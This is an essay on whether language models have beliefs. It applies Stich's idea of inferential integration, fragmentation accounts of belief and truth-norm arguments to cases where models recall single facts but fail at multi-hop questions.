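# Whether language models have beliefs, and how to test whether they use what they know in inference

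## What does it mean for a language model to hold a fact, and what is a belief?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of a passage. These models answer factual questions well enough that people casually say they know things. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Russia, and it answers "Moscow". The user then asks which country Fyodor Dostoyevsky was a citizen of, and it answers "Russia". But when the user asks for the capital of the country Dostoyevsky was a citizen of, the model gets it wrong. This example comes from *CaKE* (2025), a paper on changing the facts stored in models.

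The failure is easy to reproduce in small models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three of them on 20 questions of this sort and on the two simpler questions behind each. Together the models missed one of the 120 simple questions, but each correctly answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions in their first wording. A typical wrong answer gave the intermediate fact instead of the final one, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. *MicroLens* (2026) found the same error in a slightly larger model, which answered "Switzerland" when asked for the capital of the country containing Zurich. The failure rate varies a good deal with the model and the questions. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), which posed combined questions in several languages, reports failures of this type in at most 18% of cases.

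Such a model may believe that the capital of Russia is Moscow and have merely slipped, or it may only have learned to finish a familiar sentence. If a friend made the same mistake, we would assume distraction and ask again, because the friend's behavior on every other occasion gives us ample reason to think they believe it. We cannot rely on a model's other behavior as confidently, so it helps to know how the model works before choosing between these descriptions.

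### How a language model works

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the standard account of how developers set these weights. The network receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, then adjusts all the weights slightly so that the network would have given that token a higher probability. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. To generate text, the finished model picks a likely token, adds it to the passage, and runs again on the longer passage.

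Many of a language model's training texts mention that Moscow is the capital of Russia or take it for granted, and training adjusts the weights until "Moscow" is the likely continuation in passages like those. No one enters the fact directly, and whatever the model retains of it is in the weights, where an engineer cannot look it up like a row in a database. A fact picked up from one kind of passage is often usable in other kinds, but training does not guarantee this, so only testing can show when it is.

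A model can also get a fact from its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. If the prompt includes a paragraph stating that Dostoyevsky was Russian and that Moscow is the Russian capital, the model can use that paragraph and rely much less on its weights. Reading a prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps no trace of these facts once the text is gone. Finetuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts, does change the weights. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and experimenters use it to teach a model new facts.

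The difference between weights and prompt affects where one would look for a belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a person believes Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. Philosophers call this a standing belief and contrast it with a judgment active in the mind at a given moment. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's weights would encode standing attitudes and its passing activity would encode active ones.

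That mapping suits facts learned in training, but some systems store their memories outside the model's weights. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss "language agents", programs that wrap a language model in software with a running file of observations, plans and goals. The software adds relevant lines from the file to the model's prompt whenever the agent has to act. In one simulated town, an agent whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for a belief in such a system is a sentence in the file. The fact that Moscow is the capital of Russia has not been written down for the model in this way, so if the model believes it, the belief has to depend on the weights.

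It also matters whether the model answers directly or reasons in writing first. In direct answering, the model produces the answer first, so it has to combine any facts inside the network. In written reasoning, which researchers also call chain of thought and some companies call thinking, the model writes intermediate steps before it answers. It might begin with "Dostoyevsky was a citizen of Russia". Each token it writes joins the text from which it predicts the next one, so it then only has to recall the capital of Russia. Millière and Buckner note that writing out the steps lets a model solve some problems that have too many serial steps for a single pass through the network. Developers now train their most advanced models to reason in writing before they answer.

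A language model can answer a question wrongly and then correct itself in the same reply after writing out what it knows. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reports that in March 2025 he asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model answered iron, which is one place to the right. It then listed manganese, iron and cobalt with their atomic numbers and concluded that the element was cobalt. The model evidently had the order of the elements available from the start but didn't use it in its first answer. A test of whether a model can draw an inference therefore needs to specify whether the model may write anything down first.

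### Outputting, carrying, knowing and believing

People who say that a model "has" a fact may mean any of four things, which are easy to confuse.

People who say that a language model holds a fact may mean only that it outputs a sentence stating that fact. This is the weakest claim, since a model can produce a true sentence by copying it from the prompt or by a lucky guess. It can also produce sentences that nobody would read as statements of what it takes to be true. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines giving a model the words "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" and getting back "the Shire". This is a good continuation, but it is not evidence that the model takes the Shire to be a real place.

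A stronger claim is that the model carries the information. Shanahan accepts this in the sense in which an encyclopedia carries the information that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. For testing purposes, a model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one favorable context, and recalls the fact if it produces it in answer to differently worded questions. Millière and Buckner require more for an internal state of a network to represent something. The state must reliably carry information about that thing, and the system must use that information in its further processing. A state could meet the first condition even if nothing the model does depends on it.

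Saying that a model knows a fact is a demanding claim in philosophy. The traditional analysis takes knowledge to be justified true belief, and the entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2006, revised 2023) reports that most current treatments still count knowledge as a kind of belief, though a few philosophers dissent. On the majority view, a model that knows the capital of Russia also believes something about it. Experimenters use the word much more loosely. When *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* says that its three models know nearly every single fact, it means that they answered the simple questions correctly. This usage is harmless as long as nobody concludes from it that the experiment has found beliefs.

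The claim that the model believes the fact differs from all of these. Belief is the state of taking something to be true, which is nearly word for word the definition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Beliefs can be false, and a model that had absorbed a popular misconception might be a good place to look for a false one. Believing something also requires more than entertaining the idea, since one can suppose that it is raining to work out what would follow without believing it. What else belief requires is disputed.

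Shanahan argues that a bare language model has no beliefs because it has no way to check its sentences against the world and revise them in light of evidence. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is" doesn't amount to knowing where Burundi is, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" doesn't amount to knowing a fact about twinkling. Shanahan allows that a larger system built around a model, with access to the world, might one day be said to have beliefs.

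Millière and Buckner warn against reaching this kind of conclusion through what they call the redescription fallacy: inferring that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, it only predicts tokens, and so cannot be reasoning or doing anything else of interest. The training objective shaped the network, but we can't tell from the objective alone what the network learned to do. This seems right, so the Twinkle argument cannot settle the question by itself. Shanahan's point about contact with the world still stands, because it does not rest on the fallacy. But the encyclopedia comparison seems to understate what current models can do. An encyclopedia does not combine two entries to answer a question that neither answers alone, whereas even the small models above got about half of such questions right.

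### Three accounts of belief

Philosophers who agree that believing something means taking it to be true still disagree about what kind of state that is. An investigator would look for something different in a model under each of the three accounts relevant here.

According to representationalism, a belief is a stored representation that plays a certain role in reasoning and decisions. Someone who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites stores a representation of that fact in memory, and it counts as a belief because it is available when the person reasons about snails or decides what to do about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy estimates that most contemporary philosophers of mind largely accept this view.

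A representationalist would look inside the network for a state with the content that Moscow is the capital of Russia, then check whether that state functions as a belief. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) search for belief-like representations using probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to detect a property from a model's internal activity. In the Dostoyevsky case, a representationalist would ask whether the state behind the answer "Moscow" was active during the failed question and, if not, why not.

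According to dispositionalism, a belief is a pattern in what the believer would do, say or conclude in various circumstances. The internal mechanism doesn't matter as long as it supports that pattern. Schwitzgebel, who defends a version of this view, remarks that on a purely behavioral version, a being made of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it could behave exactly as a believer does.

Schwitzgebel also lists what a dispositionalist should look for in a language model, using "Paris is the capital of France" as one example. The model should consistently say so when asked, and rarely deny it, claim not to know it, or deny what plainly follows from it. It should use the fact when it is relevant to other questions, and this pattern should remain stable until new evidence appears. In 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that models met these criteria well for common knowledge, such as the capital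 of France, but poorly for the relative positions of elements in the periodic table. A model that correctly named the capital of Russia but repeatedly failed to use it in answering other questions would meet only some of the criteria. Schwitzgebel treats such mixed profiles as in-between cases, where neither "believes" nor "does not believe" is quite correct.

According to interpretationism, a system believes whatever an interpreter would have to attribute to it to make the best sense of its behavior as rational. The best-known defenders of this view are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. On Dennett's version, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent reveals patterns in its behavior that we would miss by thinking of it only as a mechanism. Dennett accepts that a good enough chess computer would qualify.

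An interpretationist would therefore test how well a belief predicts the model's answers. If the model believes that Moscow is the capital of Russia, it should answer the simple question correctly, which it did, and also the question about Dostoyevsky's country, which it did not. One miss is tolerable because Dennett requires only substantial accuracy. But many answers like "Denmark" and "Switzerland" would weaken the case for attributing beliefs about capitals, since the simpler description "it tends to stop at the country" would predict the model's behavior better.

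We can ask whether models have beliefs without settling whether they are conscious. Schwitzgebel's preferred form of dispositionalism does connect the two questions, because it includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as a feeling of surprise. On that view, a system without consciousness could at best be a borderline believer. To separate the questions, he coins the term "belief\*" for a state with the right behavior and the right transitions to other such states, whether or not conscious experience is involved. Chalmers similarly uses "generalized" attitudes, which a system could have whether or not it has a mind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that most theories of belief do not require consciousness.

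Inference has a role in all three accounts. Representationalists require the stored state to be available for reasoning, dispositionalists include drawing conclusions in their list of dispositions, and interpretationists look for behavior that makes rational sense. It is harder to say how much inference a belief requires. A belief cannot require perfect inference because, as Schwitzgebel notes, people often overlook the consequences of what they believe. In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich proposed a more definite standard, that a belief can combine with almost any other belief to yield new ones. It is far from obvious that a language model's grasp of the capital of Russia meets this standard, or that it has to meet it to count as a belief.

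## What is inferential integration, and why did Stich treat it as a mark of belief?

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, tried to explain the distinction between beliefs and mental states that carry information and help to cause beliefs without being beliefs themselves. He called the latter subdoxastic states, from the Greek word for opinion. People draw this distinction easily but rarely think about it, and Stich complained that psychologists of the time were ignoring it without having argued against it.

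We infer many of our beliefs from other beliefs, but the chain has to start with beliefs we don't infer. On one common view, if a pig comes into view a few meters away, you simply find yourself believing that there is a pig nearby. A good deal must happen between the light reaching your eyes and the belief, and philosophers had mostly left that process to psychology. Stich wanted to know what distinguishes the states involved in the process from the belief it produces.

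### Three states that are not beliefs

People who have never studied grammar can see a few examples of "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" sentences and then label new ones consistently, but they can't say how they do it. For simplicity, Stich assumes that their minds store the rules of the language and that these rules help produce the judgments, though he suspects the truth is more complicated. The speaker believes that the sentence is grammatical, but it seems wrong to say that the speaker also believes the rule.

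In the next example, the vision researcher Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. When the copies were identical, the pattern looked flat. When Julesz shifted a patch of one copy sideways, the patch seemed to stand in front of the other dots or behind them, depending on whether he had moved it toward the nose or the ears. Because the dots were random, neither copy contained depth information on its own, so the visual system must have registered the small mismatch between them, called binocular disparity. Viewers came to believe that some dots looked nearer than others, but they had no opinion about the mismatch.

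Stich's last example is an experiment by the psychologist E. H. Hess, who showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph, but they couldn't say why, and most couldn't point to any difference between the two. Some state in them had presumably recorded the size of the pupils and influenced their judgment.

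Stich does not argue that these states are not beliefs. He takes that to be obvious and asks what makes it so.

### Access and inferential integration

Part of his answer is access, meaning that adults can normally report what they believe when asked and become conscious of it when they attend to it. This is a claim about what would happen in normal circumstances, so a liar or a paralyzed person still has beliefs. Stich allows for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis by supposing that some mechanism blocks access the person would otherwise have. Nobody has this kind of access to the rules of their grammar, and Stich remarks that writing a grammar would be much easier if we did.

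Access separates beliefs from subdoxastic states less clearly in the case of Hess's photographs. If someone had asked the men whether the pupils were larger in one picture, some of them might have noticed that they were, and ordinary beliefs also stay out of mind until something prompts them. Stich compares the men with a woman who is thinking about other things when someone asks for her mother's maiden name. That question brings to mind a belief she already had. He suggests that the question about the pupils instead leads the men to form a new belief, perhaps with help from the subdoxastic state. But in both cases an observer would see only a question followed by the right answer, so Stich needs another reason to treat them differently.

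His reason is inferential integration. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because, given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can play a part in an inference to almost any other. In the simplest case, someone who believes *p* and comes to believe that if *p* then *q* may well conclude *q*, whatever *p* and *q* are about. Inductive reasoning can connect beliefs in many more ways. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides the causal role of belief into what typically produces a belief, what actions it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. Stich's criterion concerns the last of these.

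Suppose one of Hess's men notices that the earlobes are also larger in the retouched photograph. If he believed that the pupils were larger, he might conclude that several of the girl's features were larger. If he has only the subdoxastic state, he is unlikely to draw that conclusion unless he first forms the belief about the pupils.

Integration also concerns how a person can arrive at a state. A trustworthy person's word or an instrument reading could lead you to believe that a dot on your left retina sits slightly closer to your nose than its partner on the right. You could also infer this from an unrelated belief, given a conditional that connects the two. Stich thinks that probably no belief can lead by inference to the visual system's own record of the same displacement. That record leads only to beliefs about apparent depth and perhaps a few other features of the scene.

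In the clearest illustration, *r* is a rule of English grammar, perhaps one about which earlier noun a pronoun can refer to. A student speaks English fluently, so (on Stich's assumption) her mind stores *r* and uses it whenever she follows a conversation. Through her studies she comes to believe that if *r* holds, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Although her mind already stores *r*, she does not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If you asked her whether he was, she would say that she didn't know.

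Now suppose that she also comes to believe *r*, say from a textbook. She is likely to draw the conclusion at once, and she would do so even if the textbook were wrong and *r* were not a rule of English. The conditional and the information that *r* are the same in both versions of the story, but different kinds of state carry that information, and only the belief is available as a premise.

Stich qualifies this contrast. People do not draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs, and they often draw conclusions that don't. Some valid inferences may be psychologically impossible for us, and there may be beliefs that nobody can reach by inference. Subdoxastic states also have some connections to beliefs. A stored grammatical rule helps to produce beliefs about what someone has just said and about which sentences are grammatical, but its connections are few and specialized.

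At the end of the paper, Stich asks why access and integration go together. He suspects this is no accident but has no explanation. A system very different from us could have one without the other.

### Harman's objection

Gilbert Harman's book *Thought* (1973) contains an argument that would eliminate Stich's distinction. We judge how far away things are from cues such as overlapping surfaces and gradients of texture, and Harman finds it natural to call this inference, just as we say that a computer infers a conclusion. He concludes that the inference starts from the stimulation of the retina rather than from beliefs about how things look, because how things look is already partly a result of inference. The perceiver uses these stimulations as one uses beliefs in inference, so Harman sees some reason to say that the perceiver believes them. By the same reasoning, every state between the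 eye and the resulting belief about what is seen would also be a belief.

Stich accepts much of this. He thinks inference may well extend deep into perception. For him, that depends on whether the perceptual processes turn out to resemble ordinary reasoning, not on whether it sounds natural to call them "inference". But he rejects the principle that only beliefs can take part in inferences.

Stich argues that the distinction would remain even if we used the word "belief" more broadly. If the ordinary boundary separates states that work differently, anyone who stretches the word to cover retinal stimulation will need a new one for what we used to call beliefs. He also asks what the perceiver is supposed to believe. Harman concedes that most people know nothing about retinal stimulation, so the belief can't be that the retina is being stimulated in a certain way. He suggests that the content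 may be impossible to put into words. Stich sees no mystery about the content. He thinks we hesitate to call the state a belief because the perceiver has no access to it and can hardly reason from it.

Stich seems to have the stronger argument here, but his reply makes the criterion harder to apply. If subdoxastic states can take part in inference, then a state's role in some inference does not show that it is a belief. Whether it is a belief depends on the range of inferences it can take part in, and Stich never says how wide that range has to be.

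### People do not combine everything they believe

Inferential integration can't be as wide as "almost any other belief" suggests, or people would often fail the test. In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis reports that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but Lewis did not believe the conjunction of the three. He describes his beliefs as broken into overlapping fragments and says he relied on different fragments in different situations. In his view, we avoid trouble with such inconsistencies by not reasoning from a mixture of fragments. When he brought the three beliefs together, he decided that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

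People also fail to combine beliefs that are consistent. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan describes a friend who was watching a movie when a thunderstorm cut the power to the house. The friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs and tried to turn on the computer. The friend clearly knew that the power was out and that computers need electricity, but didn't combine the two beliefs.

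Whether someone can use what they know can also depend on how a question is asked. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, who has a neighbor called Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H. Jack immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, but he can't give her name when asked who lives in 23-H. Elga and Rayo conclude that we need an access table to explain his behavior, because a list of his information isn't enough. The table pairs each kind of situation with the information Jack can use in it. Egan pictures the same idea as an atlas. A person steers by one map at a time or by two at once, like a chess player who plays expertly while giving classmates terrible advice.

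Stich can partly defend his view because he speaks of *potential* inferences. Anyone could have stopped Egan's friend on the stairs with a word. But if a timely prompt is enough to make an inference potential, Hess's men seem to meet the condition too, since a question about the pupils might have prompted them. Stich could answer that the question gave them a new belief. Elga and Rayo consider the same reply in Jack's case, that he has no belief about 23-H until the right question creates one. They object that something already in Jack's mind must explain why he answers so quickly, and that a full account of his mind must still specify which questions bring the answer out.

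This objection doesn't refute Stich, who agrees that Hess's men were already in some relevant state, but it suggests that the contrast between recalling an old belief and forming a new one does little by itself to distinguish the cases. A better reason to treat them differently is what each person could do with the information beforehand. Jack could direct a letter to Beatrice Ogden's door or explain how he knew her. As far as we know, pupil size only made a face more attractive to Hess's men.

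Fragments can be used to explain too much. Elga and Rayo point out that an access table with a separate row for every tiny variation in circumstances would just list what the person does. Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that the term "fragment", as philosophers usually use it, does not refer to anything psychological. Elga and Rayo can accept this, because they make no claim about the mechanism behind an access table. Norby's objection also does little to help Stich, since Jack still can't produce the name, whether or not we explain this with fragments.

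### Do unspoken states pass the same test?

Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, raises a different objection to the criterion. He argues against intellectualism, the view that when people's words and actions conflict, they believe what they say. In one of his examples, Ben hears that roadworks will close the bridge on his way to work. He tells anyone who asks that he will take the long way around, then sets off for the bridge as usual. An intellectualist says that Ben believes the bridge is closed, and that whatever leads him to drive toward it is not a belief. One argument for this view, which Marley-Payne finds in Stich, is that only the states behind speech and conscious judgment are inferentially integrated.

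Marley-Payne replies that this depends on how much integration we demand. If a belief must be able to combine with *all* of a person's other beliefs, then even the things people say fail the test. Many people can't think of a four-letter English word ending in E-N-Y, although they can spell "deny" when asked. They can also come up with "many", "tiny" and "pony", and can spell "puny", so they have enough information to conclude that every vowel can come before N-Y at the end of an English word. But they can't draw that conclusion until someone points it out.

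A defender of the strict standard could say that nothing in the structure of the mind rules out this inference and that the failure is only a lapse in performance. Marley-Payne answers that if the mind consists of many closed-off modules, as some psychologists and philosophers think, then nobody has any beliefs by this standard. That answer relies on a disputed theory. He argues more persuasively that once the standard depends on hidden facts about mental structure, it loses the intuitive appeal that was the reason for adopting it.

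Marley-Payne thinks that many unspoken states pass the test if a belief only has to combine with a *sufficient number* of others. He describes a rally in the 2006 Wimbledon final in which Roger Federer set up a winning shot over several strokes, taking account of his opponent's speed and position, much too fast for conscious deliberation. But the rally mainly shows many kinds of information feeding into one activity. Depth perception also draws on many kinds of information, including perspective, size and texture, yet it leads only to a narrow range of beliefs.

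Ben is a better example. He takes his dry cleaning along on his way to the closed bridge because the cleaner is on that route, and if he wants a bagel, he changes course to pass the deli. The state that guides him combines with whatever errands he has, as we would expect of a belief that the bridge is open. Keith Frankish, replying to Marley-Payne, suggests that people have two kinds of belief, reflective and non-reflective, and that a belief needs to be integrated only with others of the same kind. Marley-Payne suspects there are more than two clusters of integrated beliefs and prefers to say that a person believes something relative to a task.

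Marley-Payne still agrees with Stich about the student and the grammatical rule, but he argues that not every unspoken state is like a stored rule. This does not refute Stich's distinction, but it weakens the link between integration and access, because Ben's state seems fairly well integrated even though Ben would deny its content if asked.

### Evans's generality constraint

Some philosophers look for the mark of belief in the structure of thoughts instead. The best-known proposal is Gareth Evans's generality constraint, which *The Generality of Particular Thought* describes as the idea that anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G* or *H*, and that *b* or *c* is *F*, for some reasonable range of cases. For example, someone who can think that Moscow is cold and that Paris is large must also be able to think that Moscow is large. The paper objects to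 two arguments for Evans's strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker version.

Inferential promiscuity is a different requirement from Evans's constraint, though Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, treats them as similar. Evans's constraint is about which thoughts a person can have, whereas Stich's criterion is about which conclusions a person's beliefs can lead to. Egan's friend could think that the power was out, that computers need power and that the computer would not work. These thoughts met Evans's constraint, but the friend did not infer the third from the first two.

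A system could also be inferentially integrated without meeting Evans's constraint. Suppose a machine stores each sentence as a single symbol with no parts, and derives *q* whenever it holds both *p* and "if *p* then *q*". With enough conditionals, any of its sentences could lead to any other. But even if *p* meant that Moscow is cold, no part of the symbol would stand for Moscow or for being cold, so the machine would have no parts to rearrange into new thoughts. A missed inference is therefore poor evidence that a thinker violates Evans's constraint, and the ability to recombine ideas is poor evidence of inferential integration.

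Evans came much closer to Stich when he wrote about speakers' unconscious knowledge of their language. In a passage Thompson quotes, Evans says that this information is "not even potentially at the service of any other project of the agent". A stored grammatical rule helps a speaker only to talk and understand, while a belief in the same rule could also help the speaker settle a bet or finish a dissertation.

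### Is integration a matter of degree?

Stich's wording suggests that inferential integration is a matter of degree. He calls subdoxastic states "largely" isolated and says that their range of inferences is "comparatively" limited. Thompson reads him this way and ranks mental states by how integrated they are, with considered judgments at the top, then explicit beliefs, then implicit ones, and subdoxastic states near the bottom. Nobody in this debate says how many inferences a state must support to be a belief, and Marley-Payne specifies only a "sufficient number".

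It is more useful to look at how varied the inferences are and what it takes to repair a failure than to count the inferences. A count would probably not help, because with enough conditionals any belief can lead to endlessly many others. Egan's friend needed only a reminder, and people who miss "deny" see it as soon as someone says the word. A reminder would not help the linguistics student, who has to learn *r* from evidence like anyone else, even though she has been using it since childhood. Hess's men fall in between, because a question might get them to notice the pupils. Stich says that our reluctance to call a state a belief is weakest in their case, which is what we should expect if the difference is one of degree.

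At the other extreme, a single successful use of a fact is not enough for belief. Elga and Rayo consider, but do not endorse, the rule that a person believes whatever they can access in at least one kind of situation. To turn a bicycle right, a rider typically starts by steering left, and every competent cyclist's body uses this fact. Most cyclists who try to explain how to turn say the opposite, yet the rule implies that they all believe a right turn starts with steering left. Elga and Rayo instead follow Schwitzgebel and ascribe a belief when a person has enough of the dispositions that go with it.

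The philosopher Grace Helton lists the claim that beliefs are inferentially promiscuous among several that help us identify beliefs, any of which we might later have to revise. Stich offered inferential promiscuity to help explain our ordinary judgments about what people believe, and we ordinarily credit people with a belief even in many cases where they fail to use it in inference. For example, we still say that Jack believes his neighbor lives in 23-H when he stands at her door and can't remember her name.

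## Is a stored fact a belief if the model does not use it in inference?

We give Jack the benefit of the doubt because he does so much else with what he knows about his neighbor. Now take a language model that names Moscow whenever someone asks for the capital of Russia, however they word the question, but never draws on this in reaching any other conclusion. Call this an isolated fact. Stich's criterion, turned into a strict requirement, yields a short argument about it:

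1. A state is a belief only if it is inferentially integrated: it can combine with almost any other belief to yield further beliefs, and many other beliefs can lead to it.
2. Some of the states in which language models store facts are not inferentially integrated.
3. Therefore, those states are not beliefs.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. One can object to premise 1 on the grounds that nobody has specified how much integration a belief needs. Premise 2 is a claim about actual models, and one wrong answer does not establish it. Egan's friend, for example, failed to combine two beliefs on the stairs but could have combined them. To support premise 2, an experimenter has to show that the model has stored the fact, can make the relevant kind of inference, and still fails to use the fact on many different questions.

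The conclusion applies only to the facts that a model fails to use in inference. A model might store the capital of Russia as an isolated fact but use the capital of France as freely as a person does. Stich's linguistics student has plenty of beliefs even though her mind also stores rules of grammar that she doesn't believe. To show that a model has no beliefs at all, one would also have to show that none of its stored facts are integrated, but even small models correctly answer some questions that require combining facts. One could argue instead that beliefs exist only in large connected systems, and that a model with too many isolated facts therefore has no beliefs. That argument would need an account of how many is too many.

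### A fact the model can state but not use

A stored rule of grammar has neither of Stich's two marks of belief, access and integration. An isolated fact in a model has only access, because the model will state it when asked but does not use it in inference. By contrast, a fairly well-integrated state guides Ben toward the closed bridge, though he would deny its content. The two marks go together in most people, but whatever causes this may be missing from a model, which learns its facts by predicting text.

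An isolated fact has one of the two marks of belief, and so could be called halfway to being one, if a model's ability to state a fact is comparable to a person's access to a belief. The comparison is reasonable in some respects. Stich's notion of access is partly about what a person would say if asked, and a model that gives the same answer to many differently worded questions does well on that part. The model may not inspect its own states before answering, but this matters little, because people who are asked "Do you believe that Moscow is the capital of Russia?" usually think about Russia rather than about their own minds.

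Still, a statement from a model is weaker evidence of belief than the same statement from a person. A person who names the capital of Russia almost always uses that information in other ways too. Developers train a model to produce text, so the model may use the stored information only to produce this particular sentence. Evans said that speakers use their unconscious knowledge of grammar for no purpose besides using language. An isolated fact in a model seems similar, except that the model uses it only to state that fact.

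For Stich, having access to a belief also includes becoming conscious of it, and a correct answer about Russia is not evidence either way about whether a model is conscious. We could leave consciousness out and define access as availability for all of speech, reasoning and action. An isolated fact would then be inaccessible as well, but only because the new definition already includes integration. It seems safer to treat a model's statement as evidence of recall and to look elsewhere for evidence of belief.

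### Does the state aim at the truth?

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) rejects the easy argument that models know things, whatever knows something believes it, and so models have beliefs. It does so for much the same reason that Shanahan gave with the encyclopedia, which is that people can learn from things that know nothing, such as a dictionary or animal tracks in the snow.

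Hofweber and colleagues hold that beliefs, unlike mere information, have truth as their standard of correctness. There is nothing defective about imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant when you are not, but believing it would be defective just because it is false, even if the belief made you more confident in the kitchen.

Hofweber and colleagues grant that the internal states of language models may represent the world and ask whether truth is the standard for those states. They think it is not in a model that has only learned to predict text. Such a model might represent the world because doing so helps it predict text, but a false, simpler representation would serve that purpose if it predicted the text better. Finetuning can change the standard. When developers reward a model for truthful answers, its states acquire a new function and can become beliefs. A camera that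 ties the model's states to what is in front of it might have the same effect, as might training on text that developers chose because it was true. Hofweber and colleagues admit that the connection between reward and truth is imperfect, since human raters reward what they take to be true.

On this account, integration is something we can demand of a system's beliefs once it has them, not what makes its states beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a toaster, to which the norms of rationality don't apply, from a person with contradictory beliefs, who violates them. They see no reason to demand consistency of a model that has only learned to imitate inconsistent text from the internet. A model finetuned for truthfulness is different, because truths don't contradict each other. Suppose such a model says that Moscow is the capital of Russia and that Dostoyevsky's country is Russia, but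 also that the capital of Dostoyevsky's country is St. Petersburg. On their view, it could have all three beliefs and be irrational. By premise 1, however, if the failure is general, the model doesn't believe that Moscow is the capital.

Human cases support both answers. Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street were inconsistent but still beliefs. Stich's student never believed the rule, so nobody would call her irrational. An isolated fact is more like Lewis's beliefs if a reminder is enough for the model to use it in the inference, and more like the student's rule if the model has to learn it again first.

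Hofweber and colleagues also define how strongly a model believes something, which makes the demand for coherence more precise. Ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and let as(*p*) be the total probability it gives to replies that agree, such as "yes" or "sure". Let ds(*p*) be the total for replies that disagree. The model's credence, or strength of belief, is then

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

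Dividing by the sum of the probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing leaves out evasive replies, such as a remark that an AI model can't discuss the topic. A model that gives a probability of 0.76 to agreeing, 0.04 to disagreeing and the rest to evasion has a credence of 0.95.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 both that Moscow is the capital of Russia and that Dostoyevsky was a citizen of Russia. Together these entail that Moscow is the capital of Dostoyevsky's country. By the laws of probability, its credence in that conclusion should be at least 0.95 + 0.95 − 1, or 0.90. If the model's replies give 0.30, its credences are far from coherent. An isolated fact would regularly produce gaps like this, but the credence in that fact would stay at 0.95 because the formula uses only replies to the direct question. Millière and Buckner report a related objection from Geoff Keeling and Winnie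 Street, who doubt that we can infer a degree of belief in what certain words mean from the probability of those words.

Having truth as a standard can't be enough for belief, because a dictionary has it too. Its editors intend it to be accurate, and a false entry is defective because it is false, yet Hofweber and colleagues don't think that a dictionary knows anything. They don't claim that the standard is enough, only that suitably trained models "might well have beliefs". A dictionary, like an encyclopedia, can't combine its entries, and the ability to do so is close to what Stich required for belief.

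In *AI, LLMs, and the Normativity of Belief* (2026), Flowerman also starts from the norm of belief, but argues that language models, given their structure, cannot have beliefs if either of two views about that norm is correct. The first, which Flowerman calls mere constitutivism, accepts that belief has a norm, but only as a trivial or conceptual truth about belief. The second, normativism, gives the norm more substance. Other philosophers deny that belief has any norm.

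A defender of model beliefs could side with the philosophers who deny that belief is governed by a norm of truth. On their view, true beliefs are usually good to have, but it is not part of the nature of belief that beliefs ought to be true. The defender could instead agree with Hofweber and colleagues that finetuning supplies the norm. A normativist might answer that finetuning only gives a state a function, as a factory gives one to a thermometer, and a thermometer that reads too high has not violated an obligation. This dispute does not depend on whether the model uses a fact in inference. If Flowerman is right, even the facts a model uses most widely are not beliefs.

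### Tacit knowledge

If an isolated fact isn't a belief, we need another account of what it is. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can have tacit knowledge, a notion that the philosopher Martin Davies developed for neural networks in 1990. Tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A system has explicit knowledge if it looks up a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France" in a database. It merely conforms to a rule if its behavior happens to fit the rule. For example, a network that tells cats from dogs may fit both the rule that cats have pointy ears and the rule that cats have slitted pupils, and its answers alone may not show which rule, if either, describes how it works. A system with tacit knowledge has no written rule, but it has an internal structure that makes its behavior fit the rule.

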